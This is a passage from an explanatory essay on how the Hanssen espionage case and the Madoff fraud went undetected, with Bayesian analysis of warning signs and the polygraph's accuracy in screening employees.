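| Soon after August 1987 | Revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing | A supervisor heard of it but made no record; colleagues quietly tried to limit what he saw |
| 1992 | Broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors | He reported it himself, as a test of security, and his managers believed him |
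| Early 1990s | Told British intelligence about a secret investigation, against his managers' decision | It hurt his chances of promotion |
| 1995–2001 | Tried to install password-breaking software | He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and kept his access |

These were breaches of rules more than signs of character. In 1992, Hanssen broke into the Soviet section chief's computer and copied a classified document. The FBI could have recorded that without forming any opinion of him, whereas a supervisor has to interpret a man's behavior to judge him arrogant or secretive. But none of these breaches reached his personnel or security file. He did receive a letter of censure and a five-day suspension in the 1990s for a physical altercation with a female support employee.

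The breaches also didn't mark a change in Hanssen's character, since he was reading files he had no business with before he sold his first secret. According to the Inspector General, they showed that he was unfit to handle secrets, though not necessarily that he was a spy or likely to become one. A complete list of breaches at the FBI would probably have included many by careless but loyal agents, because the Webster commission found poor security almost everywhere it looked. But Hanssen broke into a superior's computer and later tried to install software for cracking passwords, which few of those agents can have done.

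In 1997, the FBI had another chance to connect the break-in with spying. Interviewers were questioning Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow. When they asked whether he knew of other spies, he said he knew of none for certain but had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The Bureau did not pursue the remark because it already knew about the hacking.

### The brother-in-law's report and the savings account

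The best early tip came from Mark Wauck, Hanssen's brother-in-law and an FBI agent in Chicago. In August 1990 he heard that Bonnie Hanssen had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in her husband's dresser drawer. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor. The two men later gave very different accounts of the conversation, but the Inspector General believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed Wauck's concerns, partly because no rule required him to pass them on. The FBI had no office that collected unfavourable information about its own agents.

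Wauck's report, like the tip about Ames's house, concerned money without a known source rather than character, and the records that could have tested it would have been easy to find. Between 1985 and 1991 the KGB gave Hanssen three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash. He kept up to $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his bedroom closet and deposited much of the rest in the savings account. He spent some of it on an addition to the house, cars, school fees, and a relationship with a stripper, which he hid from his colleagues. When he had to explain his spending, he cited family wealth and successful investments.

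The FBI never asked Hanssen to fill in a financial disclosure form or take a polygraph test. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the division that hunted spies proposed random polygraphs, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared false accusations. Ames had passed two polygraphs while he was spying, so a test might well not have caught Hanssen.

Hanssen's only background reinvestigation in 25 years was in 1996. Two interviewees said his children had college scholarships, another said his wife's wealthy family helped them, and a fourth said he had money troubles. Nobody tried to find out which was true. A supervisor said Hanssen was in the "doghouse" over something involving a foreign intelligence service, and the investigator did not ask what it was. The investigators, mostly retired agents, worked from a list of topics known as CARLABFAD, which ran from character and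 associates to alcohol and drugs. According to the Webster commission, some of them asked serving agents only whether a colleague was CARLABFAD, instead of asking about each topic.

A more thorough investigator might still have missed the KGB's money in 1996. Hanssen collected a payment in December 1991 and took no more until 1999. In the mid-1990s his mother gave him more than $94,000. Recent bank statements would probably have shown that he overspent and that his mother helped him out. To find the KGB's deposits, the investigator would have had to ask for statements that were at least several years old.

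Hanssen told the Inspector General that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. He told the Webster commission that only a complete investigation of his finances and deposits could have exposed him. The second claim is too strong, since something else did expose him. The first is more plausible, though it came from a prisoner whose plea agreement required him to cooperate. If the FBI had demanded his bank statements every year, he might have kept all the cash in the gym bag, where an auditor would not have seen it. But the money would have been harder to spend, and he said he would never have spied if he had thought he was very likely to be caught.

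### Searches for his own name

In 1995 the FBI introduced the Automated Case Support system, a database of its investigations that most employees could search. That year it also sent Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer. The job took a few hours a day, and in six years nobody wrote an evaluation of his work. He had a computer connected to the database and used it to find out whether anyone suspected him. He searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, his dead drops, and the names of agents on the espionage squads.

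The system logged Hanssen's searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after someone had accused an employee. After his arrest, reviewers found that he had opened thousands of files. Investigators in both inquiries believed that reviewing the logs earlier would have singled him out.

Some of Hanssen's searches look more revealing in hindsight than they would have at the time. In 1999 nobody at the FBI knew where his dead drops were, so a search for one would have looked like a search for any other place. But an auditor could have recognised his name and address without knowing anything about the case. One search for himself might have been idle curiosity. Repeated searches, along with reading files on Russian espionage that had nothing to do with his job, would have been hard to explain.

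Hanssen told the Webster commission that he probably wouldn't have made such queries if the FBI had been monitoring computer use. Monitoring would have protected some secrets, since he took most of what he sold in his last period from this database, but it would also have left less evidence against him. The logs came too late to stop him in his most damaging years, from 1985 to 1991.

For those earlier years, the FBI had no reliable list of who had seen which files. In late 1986 it learned that Moscow had arrested the bureau's two best sources in the KGB, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. A task force of six tried to find out who in the FBI had known about them. It could not, because agents had shared the files too freely and kept poor records of who read them. The FBI therefore could not draw up an access list of its own staff like the one made for the CIA by the team that found Ames.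 In September 1987 the task force reported that it had no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not worked out how the KGB had discovered the two men.

In July 1993 Hanssen took a much bigger risk by approaching a GRU officer in the garage of the man's apartment building. He said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB and offered the officer a package. The officer refused it. The Russians, who apparently thought the FBI was trying to provoke them, officially protested to the Americans that a man claiming to be a disaffected FBI agent had offered them secrets. The FBI investigated but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the bureau's computers. He had asked other FBI employees to look up the officer for him, so a list of who had searched for the officer's name might have led back to him.

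### Years spent on an innocent CIA officer

After Ames's arrest, some losses remained unexplained, and the FBI began to search for a second spy, who was reportedly even more damaging. It decided early on that this spy worked for the CIA. The Inspector General does not name the main suspect, but press accounts later identified him as Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer.

The Inspector General considered the initial choice of Kelley understandable, given what the FBI knew at the time. An extensive investigation then found no conclusive evidence against him, yet the squad became convinced that he was guilty. It gave weight to his "ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behavior" and believed that an objective, scientific process had identified him. Once investigators assume that a suspect is a trained spy, they can attribute a lack of evidence to his skill, and almost anything he does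 may seem consistent with guilt.

The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described its suspect, Kelley, as a significant KGB spy, and asked whether the department could prosecute him. Several senior FBI managers doubted that he was the right man, but the FBI expressed no doubt in the report. Prosecutors were still reviewing it when the FBI discovered that the spy was Hanssen. The FBI later exonerated Kelley.

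Kelley's conduct misled the investigators. Hanssen's piety reassured his colleagues, but the investigators never got as far as considering it. In all those years, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in this search, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them.

Hanssen discovered the investigation in the spring of 1999, when he came across documents about it that should never have been in the database. He had the suspect's name within a day. He later said he decided to warn the KGB to "save" the man. He was also deep in debt and hoped to get about $100,000 from the Russians. He went back to spying that summer.

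### The file, the voice and the fingerprints

The Inspector General's public summary states only that the FBI "received information" identifying Hanssen in late 2000. Press accounts say that a former Russian intelligence officer sold the FBI a KGB file for about $7 million. Hanssen had never told the KGB his name, so the file did not contain it. But it reportedly included a recording of a 1986 telephone call, on which agents recognised his voice, and a plastic bag from one of his deliveries with his fingerprints on it.

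The official summary does not confirm the reported $7 million payment or the contents of the file, but some of its details are consistent with the story. Hanssen used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB in 1986, and he refused to tell the Russians who he was. The full review is also highly classified because it describes the sources involved in the case.

If the press accounts are right, the informant could not name the spy, because the KGB did not know his name either. The FBI still had to match a voice and fingerprints to one of its own agents, but nobody would have made those comparisons without the file. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) describes recruiting people inside hostile intelligence services as the most valuable tool for finding moles.

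The FBI then needed to catch Hanssen in the act. It offered him a senior post at headquarters, where agents could watch him more easily, and he started on 13 January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a dead drop. Hanssen later claimed he had suspected that his car contained a tracking device, but he went to another drop on 18 February and left a package with a letter telling the Russians that his usefulness had ended. The FBI arrested him there.

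### Hanssen's exposure in four stages

| Stage | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | The FBI lost sources and operations from 1985 on, and Ames did not explain all the losses | The damage itself |
| Singling out | Information received in late 2000, reportedly a KGB file with a recorded voice and fingerprints | An informant, and traces in the file |
| Proof | Cash and documents at dead drops | FBI surveillance |
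| Ending | Arrest at a drop in February 2001 | FBI surveillance |

The second stage, at which the FBI had failed for 15 years, supports the informant view. Warning signs in Hanssen's character contributed nothing to any of the four stages. Records of his deposits and searches could have singled him out, but nobody checked them, so they support auditing only as a missed opportunity.

Hanssen had also stopped spying twice before the FBI caught him. The first pause began after Bonnie's discovery in the basement and lasted more than four years. The second began in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed and the FBI and CIA started a new mole hunt that Hanssen knew about. He said he stopped out of guilt. The Inspector General was sceptical, because both times he had become more likely to be exposed.

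### What the FBI had changed by 2007

In 2003 the Inspector General made 21 recommendations, and the 2007 follow-up found significant progress on most of them. The FBI had introduced the financial disclosure programme that Hanssen said would have deterred him. About 10,000 employees had to file forms in 2006, and the FBI hoped to cover 19,000 by 2008. The number of people subject to periodic and random polygraphs rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. A new unit recorded and investigated security breaches, and the FBI had made considerable progress in monitoring its computers, though the details are classified.

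Other reforms were incomplete. The FBI still had no working central store for unfavourable reports about employees, which is where Wauck's warning should have gone. It had resisted creating a unit devoted only to finding spies in its own ranks and, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, agreed only in response to the follow-up. Employees could still carry paper documents out of headquarters undetected. Progress on background reinvestigations was mixed. To reduce a backlog, the FBI had stopped interviewing references and neighbours unless something else, such as a credit report, raised a concern. The Inspector General still wanted it to interview spouses and any relatives who worked for the FBI, which in Hanssen's case would have included Bonnie and Mark Wauck.

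The case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst in New Jersey, tested the new arrangements during the follow-up. He gave secret documents to current and former officials in the Philippines. He had passed a polygraph before the FBI hired him in 2004, and nobody had asked about the large debts on his credit report. On 5 November 2004 a colleague walked past his desk and saw that he had searched the case database for "Philippines" and "corruption", which had nothing to do with his work. She told the security officer the same day and mentioned that people had become more careful since the Hanssen case.

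The security officer doubted that there was a problem because, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, he reasoned that nobody would look at forbidden files on a screen that faced the room. He did not check the log. In March 2005 the FBI learned that Aragoncillo had involved himself in an associate's immigration case, but it treated this as ordinary misconduct. When someone audited his searches in July 2005, eight months after the colleague's report, the office immediately sent the results to headquarters, and an espionage investigation began the same day. Glenn Fine, the Inspector General, said that the FBI should have detected Aragoncillo "significantly earlier", according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

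## Bernard Madoff: inspections that did not verify the trades

In the Aragoncillo case, the FBI took eight months to check a log that could have confirmed a colleague's report. The SEC neglected a similar check on Bernard Madoff for sixteen years. To find out why, the office of its inspector general, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008. The SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff was making the trades he reported.

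### What Madoff claimed to do with the money

Madoff said he used a strategy called a split-strike conversion, which limits both losses and gains on shares. It has three steps:

1. Buy shares in about 40 large American companies, chosen so that together they move with a stock market index.
2. Buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level.
3. Sell call options, which bring in money now but oblige the seller to pay if the index rises above a set level. This money largely covers the cost of the puts.

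Suppose a client has $100,000 in shares, with the put level 5 percent below the current index and the call level 5 percent above it. If the index falls 12 percent in a month, the shares lose $12,000 but the puts pay about $7,000, so the client loses about $5,000. If the index rises 12 percent, she gains about $5,000 and the buyer of the calls gets the rest. If the index falls 3 percent, neither option pays and she loses about $3,000. The strategy protects against crashes but not against ordinary bad months, so an honest fund using it should lose money in many of the months when the market does.

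Madoff's clients hardly ever had a losing month. Many invested through feeder funds, which collected money and passed it to him. The largest feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, gained in 198 of 215 months and lost only 0.64 percent in its worst month, according to Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*.

Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, calculated what the strategy could have earned over the same 215 months. They simulated an investor who held the S&P 500 index and each month bought puts 5 percent below its level and sold calls 5 percent above it.

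| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average annual return | Volatility (annual standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% |

The size of Madoff's reported return was plausible, since the simulated strategy earned slightly more, but the return varied implausibly little. The Sharpe ratio, a common way to compare investments, divides the return above that of a risk-free investment by the volatility. It was 0.657 for the simulated strategy and 2.47 for Fairfield Sentry's reported returns.

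The simulation also overstated the strategy's return. It priced puts and calls as if the market expected the same volatility for both, but puts on an index are relatively expensive. When Bernard and Boyle used more realistic prices, the return fell by about 5 percentage points a year. They also cite Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang, who made the strategy's returns less volatile by setting the put's strike price close to the current index. This also lowered the return, so to match Madoff's results Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang had to assume that he picked shares well enough to add 8.5 percent a year. Bernard and Boyle point out that someone with that talent would not have needed to buy so much protection.

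### Harry Markopolos and the missing options

Bernard and Boyle did their calculations after the fraud had collapsed, but Harry Markopolos had made a similar argument to the SEC in 2000. He worked at a Boston investment firm that had sold a comparable product, and when its marketing department wanted him to copy Madoff's results, he concluded that nobody could. He resubmitted his argument in March 2001, in a version the SEC published among its exhibits as *Requested Files* (2001). He noted that Madoff had reported losses in three of 87 months, while the market had lost money in 26. In August 1998 the S&P 500 fell 14.58 percent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent.

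Markopolos also checked whether enough options existed. Madoff's strategy required puts and calls that each covered the full value of the shares. On 2 May 2000, the outstanding calls on the relevant index at the Chicago exchange covered $7.9 billion of shares, and the puts covered $9.5 billion. Markopolos thought Madoff was managing $3 billion to $7 billion, or more. Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have needed about a third of the options in the market, and other traders would have noticed. By March 2001, journalists were telling Markopolos's colleague that Madoff had over $12 billion. To protect that much, he would have needed more options than the exchange had outstanding the previous May.

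Madoff answered that he bought his options privately from banks. Employees of another investment firm, which had money with him, had already considered this explanation. In emails that SEC examiners found in April 2004, they reasoned that the exchange was too small for his trades and that no bank could plausibly be taking the other side of them privately.

Some features of Markopolos's submission made it easier to dismiss. He admitted he had no hard evidence, asked for a reward, and offered to join an SEC team undercover, in disguise. He also proposed a second explanation, front-running, in which a broker uses knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. Front-running is illegal, but Madoff's profits would have been real. SEC staff held the reward request against Markopolos, but Kotz later pointed out that a reward was available only for exposing front-running, which Markopolos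 considered the less likely explanation.

### Four inquiries that relied on Madoff

In 1992 the SEC suspected an associate of Madoff's of running a Ponzi scheme because he offered customers "100%" safe investments with steady high returns. It found that he had placed all the money with Madoff. The SEC made sure the customers got their money back, which seemed to settle the matter, but according to Kotz it does not seem to have considered that Madoff might have taken the repayment from other clients.

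The SEC also examined Madoff's firm that year and asked for Depository Trust Company (DTC) records. DTC is a clearing house that holds shares for brokers and records how many each broker has, so its records could have shown whether Madoff owned the shares on his clients' statements. But the examiners got the DTC records from Madoff. Kotz thought a request to DTC itself would have had an excellent chance of exposing the fraud.

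Markopolos took his analysis to the SEC's Boston office, which did not pursue the 2000 version. It passed the 2001 version to the New York office because Madoff's firm was there. The New York office decided a day later not to investigate. In May 2001 two publications questioned Madoff's returns. One article, Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*, reported doubts among traders, consultants and other money managers. The SEC knew about both articles but did not investigate.

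A hedge fund manager complained in May 2003 that Madoff did not seem to be trading options in the volume he claimed. The SEC's Washington office opened an examination, and its staff drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's own regulator, for trading data. They never sent it because they thought going through the data would take too long. Kotz later told the Senate Banking Committee that there would have been very little to go through, since Madoff was not making the trades (*Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010).

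The emails found in April 2004 led to a separate examination by the New York office. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff told the New York examiners that he had already given Washington the information they wanted. The discovery embarrassed them and made it harder to press him.

Both teams concentrated on front-running. They caught Madoff in contradictions, asked him to explain, and accepted implausible answers. Both also found that his little-known investment business earned much more than his well-known trading firm, but nobody treated this as a cause for concern. An assistant director on the second examination wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director took no further action, and the examiners later testified that they had never seen the reply.

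In October 2005 Markopolos submitted a longer version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. The head of the Boston office emailed his counterpart in New York to make sure somebody took it seriously. The New York lawyers asked Peter Lamore, who had worked on the recent examination, for his opinion. In an email exchange that November (Lamore, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, 2005), Lamore admitted that the warning of a Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him at first, but he felt much better after reading the analysis. He thought Markopolos lacked "the detailed understanding of Madoffs operations that we do". His supervisor, John Nee, agreed that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely, but wrote that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does".

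The examiners got much of that understanding from Madoff, by asking him how his business worked and accepting his answers. Lamore now used it to dismiss an outsider whose conclusion came from market data.

### The testimony of 19 May 2006

The New York lawyers opened an investigation anyway and questioned Madoff under oath on 19 May 2006. He came without a lawyer. He later said he had wanted to look as if he had nothing to hide, according to Fox News' *Madoff Reveals SEC Didn't Know He Was Running Ponzi Scheme*.

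The SEC transcript *Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices* (2006) shows Madoff giving long, confident answers. He said he bought options by telephone from about a dozen dealers, mostly European banks, between eight and nine in the morning, before the American markets opened. He said the banks then confirmed each trade electronically, and he agreed that these records would show which dealer had sold him which options on a given day. The SEC could have checked these details with the banks.

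When a lawyer asked why his returns were so steady, Madoff said that the strategy was designed to have low volatility, and that any academic who looked at it would say so. Three years later, Bernard and Boyle found that the strategy should have been more than four times as volatile as the returns he reported. Madoff said that some traders did better than others because "some people feel the market", and he told the lawyers that only people who didn't know what they were doing tried to work out how others made money. He also called an earlier critical article stupid and said that the woman who wrote it had been fired.

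The lawyers then went through a list of accounts that Madoff had supplied. He confirmed that his firm had one account at DTC, number 0646, and that codes in it distinguished the shares he held for clients from the firm's own. With the account number, the SEC could ask DTC how many shares he held. "Monday morning they'll call DTC and this will be over," he remembered thinking, according to a Bloomberg report in The Royal Gazette. Nobody called, and he said he was astonished. Kotz's report described this as perhaps the most egregious failure of the investigation.

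Madoff ran a genuine trading business, so the account would not have been empty, and an investigator would have had to compare the quantities. Kotz's office later did so for several dates, including the day of the testimony, and immediately saw that Madoff had traded far less than his clients' statements showed. In a prison interview reported in The Daily Beast's *Madoff Lived in Fear* (2009), Madoff said that checking the clearing account is "the first thing you do" in a suspected Ponzi scheme.

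The investigators asked the NASD whether Madoff had held options on a particular date and learned that he had not, but they did not follow up. They also drafted a letter seeking documents from the European banks but decided not to send it. In June 2006 Madoff sent them papers on five additional clients whose money he admitted to investing with the same strategy. A staff member asked why these accounts had been missing when the examiners requested a list of all his customers, according to emails in the SEC's *Madoff Production* (2006).

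But most of the investigation dealt with other matters, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He registered in 2006, but the SEC did not examine him as an adviser before the fraud collapsed. In December 2006 a "concerned citizen" wrote that Madoff had mixed a rich client's money with his own firm's and kept the gains. The same person wrote again in March 2008 that Madoff kept two sets of records.

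### How his reputation and manner protected him

Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq and had served on SEC advisory committees. Kotz told the Senate that many SEC employees did not believe such a man could be running a Ponzi scheme. During the examinations, Madoff insisted on being the main contact and sat with junior examiners for hours a day. He told them stories, dropped names and claimed to be on the shortlist to become the next SEC chairman. He became aggressive when they asked for something he did not want to provide. The examiners got little support from their supervisors, who in some cases told them to finish and move on to the next firm.

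Madoff's anger at inspectors was weak evidence of fraud, because busy executives with nothing to hide also lose their tempers with them. His wealth was weak evidence too, since the owner of a large and genuine trading firm could be expected to live well. In October 2005 an anonymous informant wrote to the SEC that the business was very secretive. Of the six complaints, this one perhaps came closest to describing a warning sign in Madoff's conduct. The others concerned returns, options, missing money and records.

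None of the complaints, as Kotz describes them, mentioned a change in Madoff. He may have been stealing for most of his career, so few people may have known him well before it started. In prison, he said he had been "worried every time" the SEC examined or investigated him, according to Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot*, and that he wished it had caught him six or eight years earlier, according to Newsday's *Madoff says SEC had no clue he was running massive Ponzie scam*. By then, expressing regret could only help him. But if he was telling the truth, he hid the strain from people who spent weeks in his office looking for something wrong.

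Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked at Madoff's claims and decided not to invest. They had much the same evidence as the SEC but no power to demand documents. The SEC's inquiries also made the fraud worse, because Madoff told hesitant potential clients that the SEC had examined him and found nothing, which persuaded some of them to invest.

### Why the money lasted until 2008

How long a Ponzi scheme lasts depends partly on the return it promises. In a hypothetical scheme that promises 20 percent a year, clients deposit $10 million at the start of each year and withdraw only their reported gains at the end. The manager invests nothing and takes nothing for himself.

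| Year | Deposits | Reported gains, all withdrawn | Owed to clients at year end | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $2m | $10m | $8m |
| 2 | $10m | $4m | $20m | $14m |
| 3 | $10m | $6m | $30m | $18m |
| 4 | $10m | $8m | $40m | $20m |
| 5 | $10m | $10m | $50m | $20m |

For five years, the manager pays every client who asks for money. His cash grows until the fourth year, so a glance at the bank balance would be reassuring. But by the end of the fifth year, he has only 40 cents for each dollar he owes.

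In the sixth year, a financial crisis cuts new deposits to $5 million. The manager reports another 20 percent gain, which brings the clients' balances to $66 million. Frightened clients ask to withdraw half of that, $33 million, but he has only $25 million.

He would have survived the same crisis if he had promised a lower return. At 10 percent, he would have had $40 million in the sixth year, and clients would have asked for about $30 million. Madoff reported returns of about 10 percent, which may help explain why his scheme lasted so long. Their steadiness probably helped too, since clients who rarely see a loss have little reason to withdraw.

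In the autumn of 2008 large banks failed and share prices fell steeply. Madoff was still reporting gains, but his clients and the investors in the feeder funds needed cash. By early December they had asked him for about $7 billion, and he had only a few hundred million dollars left. On 10 December he told his sons, who worked at the firm, that the investment business was a fraud. They reported him to the authorities through a lawyer, and FBI agents arrested him the next morning.

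### The four stages and the new custody rules

| Stage | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | Complaints from 1992 on about steady returns and, later, impossible option volumes | Reported returns and market data |
| Singling out | Markopolos and other complainants named Madoff | Tips |
| Proof | His confession, then clearing records that did not match his clients' statements | Confession and third-party confirmation |
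| Ending | Withdrawals he could not pay, followed by his sons' report and his arrest | Collapse and a tip |

The last stage fits the view that long frauds end through collapse or an informant, though Madoff's sons could report him only because the money had run out and he had confessed. The informants at the first two stages were mostly outsiders who had analysed figures. They gave the SEC good reasons for suspicion years before the collapse, but the SEC did not test what they told it, so the fraud continued.

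SEC staff examined Madoff's documents several times, but these examinations should not be counted as failures of records audits. A document that Madoff supplied was only as reliable as he was, so by accepting it the examiners were in effect judging his character. To test him without relying on his honesty, they would have needed a record from DTC, the NASD or a European bank. Whenever an outside body did send them such information, it contradicted him.

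In 2009 Kotz's office proposed that examiners investigating an alleged fraud always check a sample of trades or balances with an independent party. That December the SEC tightened its custody rule, which covers investment advisers who control their clients' money or securities. Many of these advisers must now have a surprise examination by an independent accountant every year. The custodian, usually a bank or broker, must generally send statements directly to clients.

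The requirements are stricter for an adviser who, like Madoff, holds the assets in his own firm or a related one. The accountant must be registered with the national board that oversees auditors and subject to its inspections. An accountant must also check each year that the firm's holdings agree with the records of an outside custodian such as DTC. The SEC could have made the same comparison with account 0646. But an accountant who gets the client list from the adviser can still miss any clients the adviser leaves off, as the SEC's examiners did with Madoff.

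## How well warning signs separate the guilty from the innocent

Madoff's anger at inspectors was weak evidence of fraud because honest executives lose their tempers too. Drinking, debt and expensive suits are weak evidence for the same reason. To judge how suspicious a sign is, we need to know how often guilty people show it, how often innocent people show it, and what share of the group is guilty (the base rate). Advocates of warning signs have mostly studied the guilty. Sceptics object that this gives only the first of these figures, and that the other two matter just as much.

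### Bayes' rule, a workforce and a short list

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In words, the chance that someone who shows a sign is guilty equals the number of guilty people who show it, divided by the number of all people who show it. As a formula, with G for guilt and S for the sign:

P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / [P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | not G) × P(not G)]

P(G) is the base rate, and P(S | G) is the probability that a guilty person shows the sign.

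Suppose that an agency has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and that 80 percent of the spies and 10 percent of the other employees show a certain warning sign. Eight spies and 999 innocent employees show the sign. The agency flags all 1,007 people, and each has about a 0.8 percent chance of being a spy.

Now suppose that investigators know which operations a spy has betrayed, and that only 40 people had access to all of them, roughly as in the Ames case. The spy has an 80 percent chance of showing the sign, and about four of the 39 innocent people will show it too, so a flagged person now has about a 17 percent chance of being the spy.

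Spies show the sign eight times as often as other people, so it multiplies the odds of guilt by eight in both groups. Odds of 1 to 999 become 8 to 999, which is still a chance of less than 1%, while odds of 1 to 39 become 8 to 39, or about 17%. The agency that screens its whole workforce has about a thousand people to investigate, and the team with the short list has about five.

Even on the short list, five out of six flagged people are innocent. Investigators who forget this may spend years investigating an innocent person like Brian Kelley. The absence of the sign lowers the chance of guilt from 2.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, so it doesn't clear anyone completely.

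A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 6 percent in the workforce and 62 percent on the short list, but only if the two signs were independent. Personal troubles tend to occur together. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to be late, in debt and divorced, whether or not he is a spy, so an investigator who adds up points on the critical path as if each trouble were independent evidence will overestimate the case against him.

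A warning sign can help identify spies even in a large workforce if hardly any innocent people show it. Suppose an agency has 10 spies and about 10,000 innocent employees. If 80 percent of the spies showed the sign but only one innocent employee in 10,000 did, the agency would flag about nine people, eight of them spies. Ames's bank deposits on the day after his lunches with a Soviet diplomat were close to being this kind of sign. Records lack this advantage when they show something common, such as an ordinary debt.

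The CIA investigator who complained in 1988 of "so many problem personalities" had ten suspects among only 90 people. Even if one of the 90 had been a spy, a warning sign with the invented rates above would have given each flagged person only about an 8 percent chance of guilt. According to minutes described by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, nobody could connect any of the ten to the lost Soviet sources. The same man was the only investigator on both the ten suspects and the lost sources, so looking into the suspects took up much of the effort available for investigating the losses.

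### The 2003 review of the polygraph

Researchers have tested the polygraph far more thoroughly than they have tested drinking or debt as a sign of espionage, partly because they can ask volunteers to lie. In the most thorough assessment, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies and examined whether it was accurate enough for screening employees.

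It used an accuracy index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. An index of 0.86 means that if we pick one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar will have the more suspicious result 86 percent of the time. The share of people examiners classify correctly can differ from 86 percent, because it depends on the proportion of liars among those tested and on how strong a reaction examiners count as a failure.

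| Evidence | Sets of data | Examinations | Median accuracy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory studies | 52 | 3,099 | 0.86 |
| Field studies, from real case files | 7 | 582 | 0.89 |

Results varied widely around these medians. When examiners wrongly failed about 10 percent of truthful people, they caught between 43 and 100 percent of the liars, depending on the study. The National Research Council could not explain most of this variation.

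It also thought both medians were too high. The laboratory volunteers, many of them students, lied about mock crimes and had little to lose. In the field studies, examiners often knew the other evidence, and researchers needed cases in which the truth had come out, for example through a confession. Such cases may overrepresent the test's successes, because a guilty person who fails may confess under questioning, while one who passes may never confess.

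All 57 polygraph studies concerned specific incidents, where a question such as "Did you take a file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. In screening, the examiner asks whether an employee has ever disclosed secrets to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may wonder whether a remark to his wife counts. The National Research Council judged the research on screening "too limited to support any judgments", though it expected the polygraph to be less accurate in screening than in specific incidents.

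To show the consequences, it used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is above its estimate of what the polygraph could achieve. Examiners could choose a sensitive threshold, at which a weak reaction counts as a failure, or a lenient one.

| | Sensitive threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
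| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

At the lenient threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but an agency could get 99.9 percent right without the test by declaring everyone innocent. The example also assumes, as the National Academies (2002) pointed out, that no spy uses countermeasures (deliberate mental or physical efforts to alter the readings).

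Shortening the list of people tested would help more than improving the test. According to the National Research Council, at the sensitive threshold about 208 innocent people fail for each spy caught if one employee in 1,000 is a spy, 21 if one in 100 is, and about two if one in ten is. (The first figure is slightly higher than the table above implies.) By the same calculation, about eight innocent people fail for each spy caught if the list has forty people and one is a spy. By comparison, lowering the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.80 only about doubles the number of innocent people who fail.

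Even the less accurate test is useful in a police investigation where half the suspects are guilty. If examiners set it to catch half the liars, a suspect who fails has an 81 percent chance of being guilty, but an employee who fails the same test in a screening programme has only about a 0.4 percent chance if one employee in 1,000 is a spy. The real rate may be lower. The National Research Council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. That count leaves out Earl Pitts and anybody still undetected, but ten times as many spies would still be only one in 10,000.

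After Ames passed his polygraph in 1991, the investigators became less suspicious of him. They had some reason to if the test caught most spies. But with the lenient threshold in the table, passing would have reduced the chance that someone on a list of forty was guilty only from 2.5 to about 2 percent. The committee worried that such overconfidence might lead agencies to relax their other checks.

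Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Supporters of the main polygraph technique have since claimed that newer research shows an accuracy of at least 90 percent. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) examined the studies published after the review, found their quality little better, and concluded that the review's main findings still stood. Even if examiners correctly classified 90 percent of both spies and innocent employees, nine spies and 999 innocent people in the imagined workforce would fail the test.

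Unaided judgement is worse. *Lie Detection*, a review in a psychology journal, reports that people can barely detect lies from nonverbal cues and do better when they systematically analyse what someone says. Colleagues are therefore unlikely to recognise a spy by his manner.

### Hindsight and what a fair test needs

Polygraph researchers at least compare liars with truthful people, but most research on other warning signs starts with known offenders. This exposes it to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was.

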